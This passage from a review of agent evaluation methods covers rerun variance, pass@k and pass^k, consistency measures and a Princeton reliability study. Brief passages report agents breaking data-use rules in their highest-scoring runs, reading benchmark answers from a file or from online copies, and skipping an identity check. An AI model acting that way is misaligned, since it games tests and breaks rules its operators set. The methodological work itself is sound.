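V_task is the variance in success probability across tasks, and V_rerun is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding more runs per task reduces only the V_rerun term, while adding more tasks reduces both terms.

For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the standard deviation of 1.1 points between rounds implies a V_rerun of 500 × 0.011², or about 0.06. When each attempt is scored as a success or failure, V_task and V_rerun add up to s(1 − s), where s is the average score. Here s is 63.5%, which leaves about 0.17 for V_task.

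| Runs of each task | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 0.35 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.9 points |

Running these tasks ten times as often makes the score a much more precise estimate of performance on them, but hardly improves it as an estimate of performance on other tasks. If the evaluator could do 2,000 runs, running each of the 500 tasks four times would give a standard error of 1.9 points for tasks of this kind, while running 2,000 different tasks once each would give 1.1.

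Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern in 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Unlimited reruns would narrow the margin of error in estimating performance on new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The gain is small because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. The models wrote each solution in a single reply at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more with agents whose results on the same task vary more between runs.

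Runs of the same problem resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence about new problems. A common mistake is to ignore this and put every result into the usual formula for a standard error. In the same study, doing this with all 495 results from five runs of 99 problems gave a margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for these 99.

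Reruns are worth more when the evaluator compares two agents on the same tasks. If both agents find the same tasks hard, the difficulty largely cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's, task by task. For this paired comparison, Miller gives the number of tasks needed as

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + V_A / K + V_B / K) / δ²

Here V_A and V_B are the rerun variances of the two agents, and ω² measures how much their true difference varies from task to task. Setting ω² to zero and solving for K gives the formula of Bjarnason and colleagues. So their figure of 36 rounds is correct if only these 500 tasks matter, or if A's advantage over B is the same on every task. Otherwise, adding runs eventually stops helping. In one of Miller's invented examples, with 198 tasks, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and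 unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

The size of ω² depends on how alike the agents are. Wang measured both kinds of noise across a very large number of model pairs and found that rerun noise usually exceeds task noise in paired comparisons. In one SWE-bench Verified test of two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error due to reruns was about six times the standard error due to tasks. A developer who wants to know whether a small change improved an agent is also comparing two similar agents, and should run each task many times. This is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues, which concerns the score of a single model rather than a comparison.

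Temperature also affects how much of the noise comes from tasks and how much from reruns. In one of Wang's coding tests, task noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and rerun noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to steady a score, because this can turn rerun noise, which more runs could remove, into task noise, which they can't. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature zero turns each into a certain success or a certain failure, then V_task triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

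Wang also criticises Terminal-Bench for publishing margins of error that reflect only the variation between reruns. Those margins are right for a reader who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, but with fewer than 100 tasks, they can badly understate the uncertainty about how an agent would do on other tasks.

### Tests in which reruns seem to matter less

Some researchers have rerun their tests and concluded that the variation is small. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 tasks in which a simulated user sends pictures, such as a photograph of an event poster, and the agent has to act on them with tools. When they ran the whole test three times, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. They also had the grader, another language model, judge the same trajectories three times, which gave standard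 deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. The ranking did not change in either experiment.

These standard deviations are not much smaller than those on SWE-bench Verified. The conclusion differs mainly because the gaps between agents are larger. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 both scored 41.5% in the main results, and the agents directly below and above them scored 36.4% and 48.1%, so noise of about 1 point was unlikely to change their order relative to those agents. The top two agents scored 48.8% and 48.1%. Ma and colleagues did not rerun them, and a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

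Three repetitions also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value were twice as large, an estimate this low would still occur about one time in five. In the Kimi 2.6 figures, for example, the grader alone appears to vary more than the complete test, even though the test includes the grader. The figures still suggest that the grader may contribute about as much noise as the agent. If so, grading each trajectory several times would be an inexpensive improvement.

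*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated programming agents in 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user, making 32 test points. In five repetitions with GLM-5.1, the overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet in automated checks of the finished work, the agent passed 15 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, half of the total.

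The index is steady partly because the automated checks make up only one sixth of it. The other five sixths are scores from a language model that reviews the trajectory. If the points vary independently, the number of passes at each point implies that the share of points passed would vary by about 6 percentage points from one repetition to the next. An index of 67 with a standard deviation of 0.94 is a reasonable basis for comparing this agent with a much better or worse one, but a user who took it to mean that the agent behaves the same way each time would be wrong.

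### What to report and what it costs

A score needs to come with the number of tasks, the number of runs of each, and a standard error, labelled as applying either to the tasks tested or to tasks of that kind in general. For Devstral-2, an adequate report would be that the agent solved 63.5% of 500 tasks, averaged over ten runs of each, with a standard error of 0.35 points for these tasks and 1.9 points for tasks of this kind. A comparison should give the paired difference and its standard error, because readers cannot work these out from two separate scores. Publishing the result of every run lets others do the calculations. The tools for this exist, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes their adoption as uneven.

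The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance and report all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. In the flight-delay test, this would have selected a run that broke the rules about which data the agent could use. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

Expense is a serious objection to doing enough runs to detect small differences. Detecting a 1-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified takes 36,000 runs in total, more than half as many as the entire study by Bjarnason and colleagues. That study used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for the two models the researchers ran themselves, plus calls to Devstral-2 through Mistral's API. Few academic groups could do that many runs for every small improvement. It makes more sense to work out first how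 large a difference would change the decision. A firm that would switch agents only for a 5-point improvement may need just two or three rounds.

When the aim is a score that holds for new tasks, the choice between more runs and more tasks depends on their prices. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task as

K = √( (V_rerun / V_task) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

With their variances, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs of each task are best when a new task costs about 88 times as much. Agent runs cost more than the single replies in their test, which favours fewer repetitions, but agent tasks are also expensive to write and check, which favours more.

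Another way to save money is to run only some of the tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to work out what share of a benchmark's tasks an evaluator would need to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents is better. The share was 15% for AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps, 25% for *τ-bench* and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. Huang treated the full benchmark's result as correct, although it may itself depend on a lucky run. The shares differ so much that an evaluator cannot safely carry over a shortcut from one benchmark to another.

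An evaluator can reasonably start with two or three runs of every task, which Zhou and colleagues found sufficient for a usable estimate of the two variances. The evaluator can then calculate whether the remaining budget is enough to detect the difference that matters, and whether to spend it on more runs or more tasks.

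## Choosing between pass@k, pass^k and other measures

An agent that always fails the same tasks can have exactly the same success rate as one that occasionally fails any task. Evaluators have several other measures to distinguish the two. The two most common have similar names, but pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

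### At least one success, or nothing but successes

The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *PythonSaga* (2024), a set of programming problems, traces it to work on code generation by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. A model writes k programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one program passes all the unit tests, small automatic checks of what a program does. Programmers who have such tests can keep the program that passes and discard the rest, so failed attempts matter little to them.

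When a customer asks a shop to exchange a lamp, the agent handling the request gets only one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work. The measure is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. When k is 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the success rate.

An evaluator usually does more than k runs of each task. If c of m runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

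pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The pass@k estimate is the share of these choices that contain at least one success, and the pass^k estimate is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator then averages each estimate over the tasks.

Seven of the bookkeeping agent's ten runs succeeded. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from the ten. Every choice includes at least one success, because only three runs failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. All five runs succeeded in only 21 of the choices, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or about 0.083.

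A shortcut is to calculate 0.7⁵, which is 0.168, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines pass^k this way. With few runs, the shortcut gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the agent's true success probability is 0.7, the true pass^5 is 0.168, but the shortcut averages 0.24 over many sets of ten runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the pass@k estimate above, points out that the matching shortcut for pass@k is too low on average.

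The counting formulas are correct on average, but the estimate for a single task can change sharply with one or two more successes. Six successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 0.02, eight give 0.22 and nine give 0.5. These changes get larger as k approaches m, the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that look up information, takes an agent with eight successes in ten runs, estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, and concludes that eight users in a row have only that chance of all being served well. A true success probability of 80% would give 16.8%, and one more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate to 20%. An evaluator should either choose k well below m or average over many tasks.

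The formulas also require m to be a number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against software that counts unit tests instead. In its example, an agent submits one program, which passes four of ten unit tests. If each test counts as an attempt, pass@5 is 0.976, even though the agent's only program failed.

### Two agents with the same success rate

The two agents described earlier both average 70% over ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same seven, while the erratic agent solves each task 70% of the time.

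| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.168 |

A programmer with good unit tests should prefer the erratic agent, because at least one of five attempts will solve almost any of the tasks. A firm that wants to leave an agent unattended should prefer the steady one, because it solves seven of the tasks every time.

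Real agents usually lie between these extremes, so the average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves another 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.7, and 0.7² is 0.49, but its pass^2 is the average of 1² and 0.4², which is 0.58. Whenever success probabilities differ between tasks, raising the average to the power k underestimates pass^k, because the agent keeps solving the easy tasks however often it repeats them. The corresponding calculation for pass@k overestimates it.

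In the original *τ-bench* results from 2024, for example, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. This was strong evidence of inconsistency, and it made pass^k popular. But if the agent had been equally reliable on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸), so its reliability must have varied a lot between tasks. Yao and colleagues also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and found that success rates varied widely.

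*LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a way of generating practice tasks for agents, reports a success rate of 81.6% and a pass^4 of 56.1% on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. It presents this as a severe decline, but pass^4 would have been even lower, at 44%, if the agent had had an 81.6% chance of success on every task.

Such gaps can come from hidden conditions that repeated runs share, such as the state of a cache, as well as from differences between tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes these shared conditions and proves that they raise pass^k and lower pass@k. For example, suppose the bookkeeping agent succeeds 90% of the time on days when the accounting software is fast and 50% of the time on equally common days when it is slow, so its overall rate is still 70%. Five runs on one randomly chosen day will all succeed with probability 0.31, compared with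 0.168 for five runs on five separate days. The single-day figure would mislead a firm that uses the agent once a week.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, note that pass^k equals the success rate to the power k only if the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. They report systematic violations, but their evidence concerns steps within a run rather than separate runs. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded in 75.8% of runs on short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones with independent errors, the model would succeed in 33% of runs on long tasks, but it succeeded in only 22.2%.

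An early mistake may well make later mistakes in the same run more likely, as Khanal and colleagues suggest. A long task may also be harder than four short ones. Neither explanation implies that a failure in one run makes the next run of the same task more likely to fail, which is what matters for pass^k.

The paper also gives GPT-4o's *τ-bench* result as 61% pass@1 and 25% "pass@8". This is an error, because pass@8 can never be lower than pass@1.

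### Where pass@k and pass^k mislead

An erratic agent's high pass@k is useful only if a person or program can pick out the successful run. In the bookkeeping test, seven runs were correct, one left out the invoice, and two looked finished but contained errors. The firm could restore the accounts and try again whenever the invoice is missing. If these proportions hold, it would then end up with correct accounts at most 78% of the time (0.7/0.9), however many attempts it allows. The firm would need a check that also caught the wrong date and the wrong customer to reach 99.8%, the pass@5 of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

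A low pass^k can come from lack of ability as well as from inconsistency. An agent that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 0.20, and an agent that solves each task 72.5% of the time has the same score. The evaluator also needs the success rate to tell them apart.

For any agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, pass^k falls as k grows, so a fall alone is not a discovery. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agent tests, cites a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34% as an empirical finding that exposes a hidden gap in reliability. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would produce the same figures (1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³), so the gap adds no information for someone who already knows that the agent has that chance on every task.

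The value of k should therefore depend on how people will use the agent. If a firm has an agent run the same payroll task every month, and a single failure in a year would be a disaster, pass^12 is a sensible measure. If each failure only takes an hour to correct, the firm can calculate the expected hours of correction from the success rate alone.

The choice of measure also depends on whether the agent will repeat one task or do many different ones. For GPT-4o on *τ-bench*, the chance of serving eight customers correctly in a row was about 25% if all eight had the same randomly chosen request. If each customer's request was instead picked independently from the same pool, the chance was 0.612⁸, or about 2%. A shop is usually closer to the second situation, so pass^8 greatly overstates the chance of eight successes in a row.

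When a grader gives a score from 0 to 1 instead of a pass or fail, both pass@k and pass^k depend on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, sets it at 0.75. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking by pass^3 much the same, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same order). At a pass mark of 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74, so roughly one pair of models in eight swapped order. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass^k a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, but evaluators can make that bound more pessimistic by raising the pass mark.

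### Agreement between outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score, (2p − 1)², is meant not to reward success. Averaged over tasks, it is 1 for the steady agent and 0.16 for the erratic one.

The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance between runs, which is at most 1/4. Two runs of a task agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and outcome consistency is equivalently twice that probability minus 1.

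With few runs, the estimate is too high. Suppose success on a task is a pure coin flip, so that p is 0.5 and the true outcome consistency is 0. Five runs can give these results:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Estimated outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 5/16 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 5/8 | 0.04 |

The average estimate is 0.2. In general, with K runs and a true outcome consistency of C, the estimate is too high by (1 − C)/K on average. An evaluator can correct an estimate E by calculating (K × E − 1)/(K − 1), which turns 0.2 into 0. For the bookkeeping agent's ten runs, the correction lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.07.

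Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and do not make this correction, so an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on their scale. The bias matters less for comparisons between agents that all had five runs, although it raises the scores of the least consistent agents most. An earlier draft of their paper calculated the measure incorrectly, so figures copied from that draft may not match the current ones.

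Outcome consistency depends partly on ability. An agent with an average success rate of s cannot score below (2s − 1)². At 70%, scores can range from 0.16 to 1, and the two agents in the example are at the ends of that range. At 95%, the range is only 0.81 to 1. Very good and very bad agents are therefore bound to look consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far enough from perfect for the measure to add information. That is true on hard tasks, but on easy ones the success rate already determines most of the score.

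Faulty tasks can also inflate the score, because an agent that does them properly may be marked wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* after other researchers found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

A variance-based measure may reveal little about consistency. Khanal and colleagues divide the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones and describe the ratio as a sign of run-to-run variability. But they take the variance across tasks, so the ratio largely reflects the success rates. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 93.9% of runs on shorter tasks and 83.2% on longer ones. These two rates alone would give a ratio of about 2.4, compared with the reported 2.6.

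### Agreement between trajectories and costs

Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories in two ways, using the list of actions in each run. Suppose two runs of the bookkeeping task contain these actions:

- Run A: search customers, create customer, open invoice, save invoice
- Run B: open invoice, search customers, create customer, save invoice

To compare the order, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, and divide by the length of the longer list. Here it takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5, and the consistency score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

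To compare the mix of actions, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each action in the two runs, and a is the average of p and q, this is

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/a) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/a)

The divergence ranges from 0 for runs with identical mixes of actions to 1 for runs with no action in common. Runs A and B contain the same actions, so their divergence is 0 and their score is 1. If run A had searched for the customer twice in a row, its mix would score 0.98 against run B's. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages the score over all pairs of runs of each task, then over tasks.

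These scores depend heavily on what counts as the same action. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent calls the same tool in two runs but fills in an optional setting in only one. The two runs look identical because the record contains only tool names. The bookkeeping run with the wrong invoice date could likewise get a perfect trajectory score when compared with a successful run. Recording every argument would catch the wrong date but also count harmless differences, such as two spellings of a search term.

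Raj and colleagues also try giving more weight to differences late in a run, because an agent often has to explore at the beginning. In one test on database tasks, this raised the score for order from 0.65 to 0.71 for an agent whose runs differed mainly near the start, and lowered another agent's score from 0.43 to 0.38. The weighting helps to locate the differences, but it is a risky measure of how serious they are, because a damaging choice can come early, as it did for the agent that typed "Dana" into the customer form.

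For costs, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation between runs by the mean, average this ratio over resources such as money, time and tool calls, and convert the result into a score:

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

If the successful runs of a task cost $0.30 on average with a standard deviation of $0.10, the score for cost is exp(−1/3), or 0.72. The score includes only successful runs, since a run that gives up early costs less only because it didn't finish the task. Someone setting a budget would probably learn more from the dollar figures, including the cost of the most expensive runs.

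Rabanser and colleagues then average outcome, trajectory and resource consistency into one figure, but the separate scores are more useful. An agent with scores of 0.16, 0.75 and 0.72 would get 0.54, which looks moderate even though its outcomes are as inconsistent as the erratic agent's.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a measure that psychologists and medical researchers have long used to check their instruments. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

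ICC = V_task / (V_task + V_rerun)

V_task and V_rerun are again the variances between tasks and between runs of the same task. The steady agent has an ICC of 1 because all its variance is between tasks, while the erratic agent has an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues follow a medical guideline and treat values below 0.5 as poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and above 0.75 as good.

They ran each question 64 times on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search. The ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. With fewer runs it was too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the ICC was 0.43 after two runs, 0.34 after eight and 0.30 after 64.

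Much of this drift seems to come from how they calculate V_task. They take the variance of the tasks' average scores, but with T runs per task, those averages still contain rerun noise with variance V_rerun/T. Subtracting V_rerun/T would remove the bias, and an evaluator could then get a usable ICC from fewer runs, given enough tasks.

A more serious problem is that the ICC depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the agent. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent. But V_rerun and outcome consistency, which can be calculated from their figures, support the opposite conclusion.

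| Hardest GAIA level | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| V_task | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| V_rerun | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.62 |

GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's. Its ICC is higher only because some questions were easy for it and others hard, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them. GPT-5 is the better agent here, but it is less consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the variance between runs alongside the ICC, and they warn that a low ICC can mean the tasks are too similar in difficulty.

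The ICC is more useful for planning a test than for ranking agents. Zhou and colleagues choose the number of runs per task using the ratio V_rerun/V_task, which equals (1 − ICC)/ICC. An ICC of 0.30 gives a ratio of 2.3, which makes repeated runs valuable. GPT-5's ICC on the easiest level is 0.77, which gives a ratio of 0.3, and at that ratio new tasks are usually a better use of the money.

### Statistical tests of consistency

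Raj and colleagues treat consistency as a hypothesis to test. For each task they score the similarity of every pair of outputs from 0 to 1 and average the scores, which statisticians call a U-statistic. In their experiments, a pair scores 1 if both runs pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. They then average over M tasks to get U and calculate

T = √M (U − 1) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the tasks' scores. A strongly negative T leads them to reject the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly consistent.

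This hypothesis is not very useful. A single pair of runs with different outcomes disproves perfect consistency without any statistics. If the agent were perfectly consistent, every task would score 1, σ would be 0 and T would be undefined. The confidence interval that Raj and colleagues also provide is more helpful, because an evaluator can use it to check whether agreement exceeds an acceptable level, such as 95%.

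The compared outputs also come from different versions of the task. Raj and colleagues reword the instructions, add typos or change the environment, for example by moving a bug description into an issue tracker that the agent has to search. Disagreement between outputs can therefore reflect a lack of robustness to these changes as well as ordinary variation between runs.

Their separate test for trajectories deals with this better. It compares the similarity of runs within each version of the task with the similarity of runs across versions:

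(average similarity within the original) + (average similarity within the altered version) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The result is zero on average if the change doesn't affect how the agent works, even if its trajectories vary widely in both versions. This makes it a sound test of robustness, but a highly inconsistent agent can still pass it.

### Whether the route matters when the result is right

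The main argument for caring about trajectories is that somebody may have to check them. An auditor who has examined one run of a payment task knows little about the next if the agent does it differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying trajectories make an agent's code changes harder to review and undo. A correct result can also hide a broken rule. In one of their examples, an airline's agent accepts a booking number instead of checking the caller's identity. It changes the booking for the right person, but the same shortcut would help an impostor do so too.

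However, many tasks have several good solutions, as runs A and B show. Yao and colleagues grade the final database, partly so that different conversations can count as successes. An agent that can take another route may also cope better when a page fails to load. Rabanser and colleagues allow evaluators to leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score when variety is welcome.

As a compromise, Raj and colleagues suggest grouping trajectories by strategy and measuring consistency only within each group. This would not penalize an agent for alternating between two sound methods. The idea is attractive but still unproven. When they tried it, they concluded that tool names alone gave too little information about how the runs differed.

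For most purposes, it seems better to check each trajectory for the steps that matter than to measure how similar the trajectories are. Trajectory consistency can be perfect for an agent that skips the identity check in every run, and low for one that always makes the check but varies its other steps. Low consistency is a good reason to read more of the logs, but it is not a failure in itself.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

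The usual preferences reverse when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. Evaluators should then use pass@k, with k as large as the number of attempts an attacker could make. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of runs. An attacker who can try 50 times and recognise a success has a 92% chance of at least one. Yet the same agent might appear both incapable and dependable, because its pass^5 is practically zero and its outcome consistency is 0.81.

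| What the evaluator wants to know | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How often a single run succeeds | Success rate (pass@1) | Says nothing about which tasks fail |
| Whether several attempts would solve a task | pass@k | Needs a check that catches every failure |
| Whether k repeats of one task would all succeed | pass^k | k must match real use |
| Whether k different tasks would all succeed | Success rate to the power k | Assumes independent tasks of the kind tested |
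| Whether runs agree, right or wrong | Outcome consistency | Correct it for the number of runs; read it with the success rate |
| Whether the agent works the same way each time | Edit distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence | Depends on how much detail the action record contains |
| Whether costs are predictable | Standard deviation divided by the mean | Look at the most expensive runs too |
| Whether to buy more runs or more tasks | Intraclass correlation | Unsuitable for ranking agents by consistency |
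| Whether a change to the task alters how the agent works | Trajectory test of Raj and colleagues | Measures robustness, not consistency |
| Whether an agent could do something dangerous | pass@k | k must match the attempts an attacker could make |

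## Judging how consistent current agents are

Agents complete a far larger share of their tasks than they did in 2024, but this does not by itself show that repeated runs of the same task have become more alike. Rabanser and colleagues measured success rates and reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Success rates rose steeply over that period, while reliability, as they measure it, improved only slightly.

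### The Princeton study

Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 *τ-bench* airline tasks that other researchers had found free of errors. It attempted each one five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

To test robustness in further runs, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

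The current figures come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks.

| | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.5 succeeds more often than most of the other agents, but only three of them are less consistent. Its consistency also differs widely between benchmarks, which its average doesn't show. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists 0.84 on *τ-bench* and 0.61 on GAIA, where the agent has to navigate the open web.

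Comparisons between model generations suggest that reliability has improved more slowly than success rate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had noticeably higher success rates than their predecessors, but Princeton found them no more reliable on GAIA. The gap between the worst and best agents, 63 points in success rate and 0.18 in reliability, isn't evidence of this because the two measures are on different scales.

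Rabanser and colleagues' overall score is not independent of ability, although they describe their measures that way. Across the 15 agents, its correlation with the success rate is about 0.92. Much of this correlation comes from the predictability score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.83 if it succeeded in 80% of runs and 0.35 if it succeeded in 20%, although in both cases its ratings don't help predict which runs will succeed.

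Consistency is less closely tied to success, with a correlation of about 0.54. The five agents that succeed in more than 70% of runs have consistency scores from 0.72 to 0.84, and the three that succeed in less than 30% score from 0.72 to 0.76. The main conclusion therefore still holds. For consistency, it may even overstate how much the newer models have improved, because some of the improvement in overall reliability comes from counting their higher success rate again.

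The first draft used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. It scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

The researchers also found faults in their GAIA scaffold. An agent could open a file containing the correct answer, or find it on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component made the agent fail every task involving an Excel file, and the outcome measure counts repeated failure as perfect consistency. The researchers have fixed these faults, but they used only one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could give different results.

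### Robustness to faults and rewording

Most agents scored close to 1 when tool calls failed or data formats changed, but the result for tool failures is weaker than it looks. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of calls, and in their published pseudocode the test software then tries to recover up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail about 10% of the time, so the agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls. A real outage could be much harder to handle.

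Rewording hurt performance more. On GAIA, scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, where 0.66 means that the agent kept 66% of its original success rate. Rewording hurt most of the leading models less on *τ-bench*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline's agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead to a very different web search.

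### Why weak agents can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

An agent can have high outcome consistency simply because nearly all of its runs fail. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, four agents share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Three of them succeed in 68.5% to 79.2% of runs, and the fourth in only 12.9%.

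Splitting failures into a systematic part and a random part makes the difference visible. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its failure rate is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the systematic error. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the agent's average result is p, and the systematic error is the square of its shortfall, (1 − p)². The second term is the variance between runs, p(1 − p). The bookkeeping agent, with p = 0.7, fails in 30% of runs, of which 9 percentage points are systematic and 21 are random. The random share of its failures is therefore 70%, and in general this share equals p.

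For a whole benchmark, the random share is V_rerun divided by the failure rate. The table gives this share for three agents on GAIA, corrected for the small number of runs. The tracker's figures name only one of these agents, GPT-5.5.

| GAIA | Success rate | Chance that two runs disagree | Random share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least successful agent | 12.9% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 25% | 34% |
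| Most successful agent | 79.2% | 10% | 24% |

The least and most successful agents are equally consistent, but their failures have different consequences for a user. Almost all of the least successful agent's failures are systematic, so trying again would rarely help. About a quarter of the most successful agent's failures are random, as are about a third of GPT-5.5's. A second attempt could fix some of these random failures if the user could recognise the correct answer.

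The random share of an agent's failures on a task equals p, its success rate, so the share tends to rise as agents improve. A rising share therefore doesn't mean that an agent has become more erratic. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, the random share grows at each step, but the amount of random failure increases in the first step and decreases in the second.

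Difficulty also affects consistency unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency usually rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels, depending on the model. It did not usually dip at the middle level, where one might expect an agent to vary most because it solves the questions only some of the time. Costs became less predictable on the harder levels for most models, and the Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions there.

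### The same tools in a different order

Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents score an average of 0.84 for using the same mix of actions from run to run and 0.70 for using them in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary in when they take them. They see this as a weakness in planning.

However, the formula for order is stricter. If one run has four different actions and another repeats the first action before doing the rest, the pair scores 0.98 for mix but only 0.80 for order, even though the agent has not reordered anything. Some of the gap between the averages of 0.84 and 0.70 must come from extra or missing steps, but they do not show how much.

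In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked more closely at what changes between runs. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0. A typical task was to find a contact's address and send an email. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same answer to the same request, so the variation had to start with the model.

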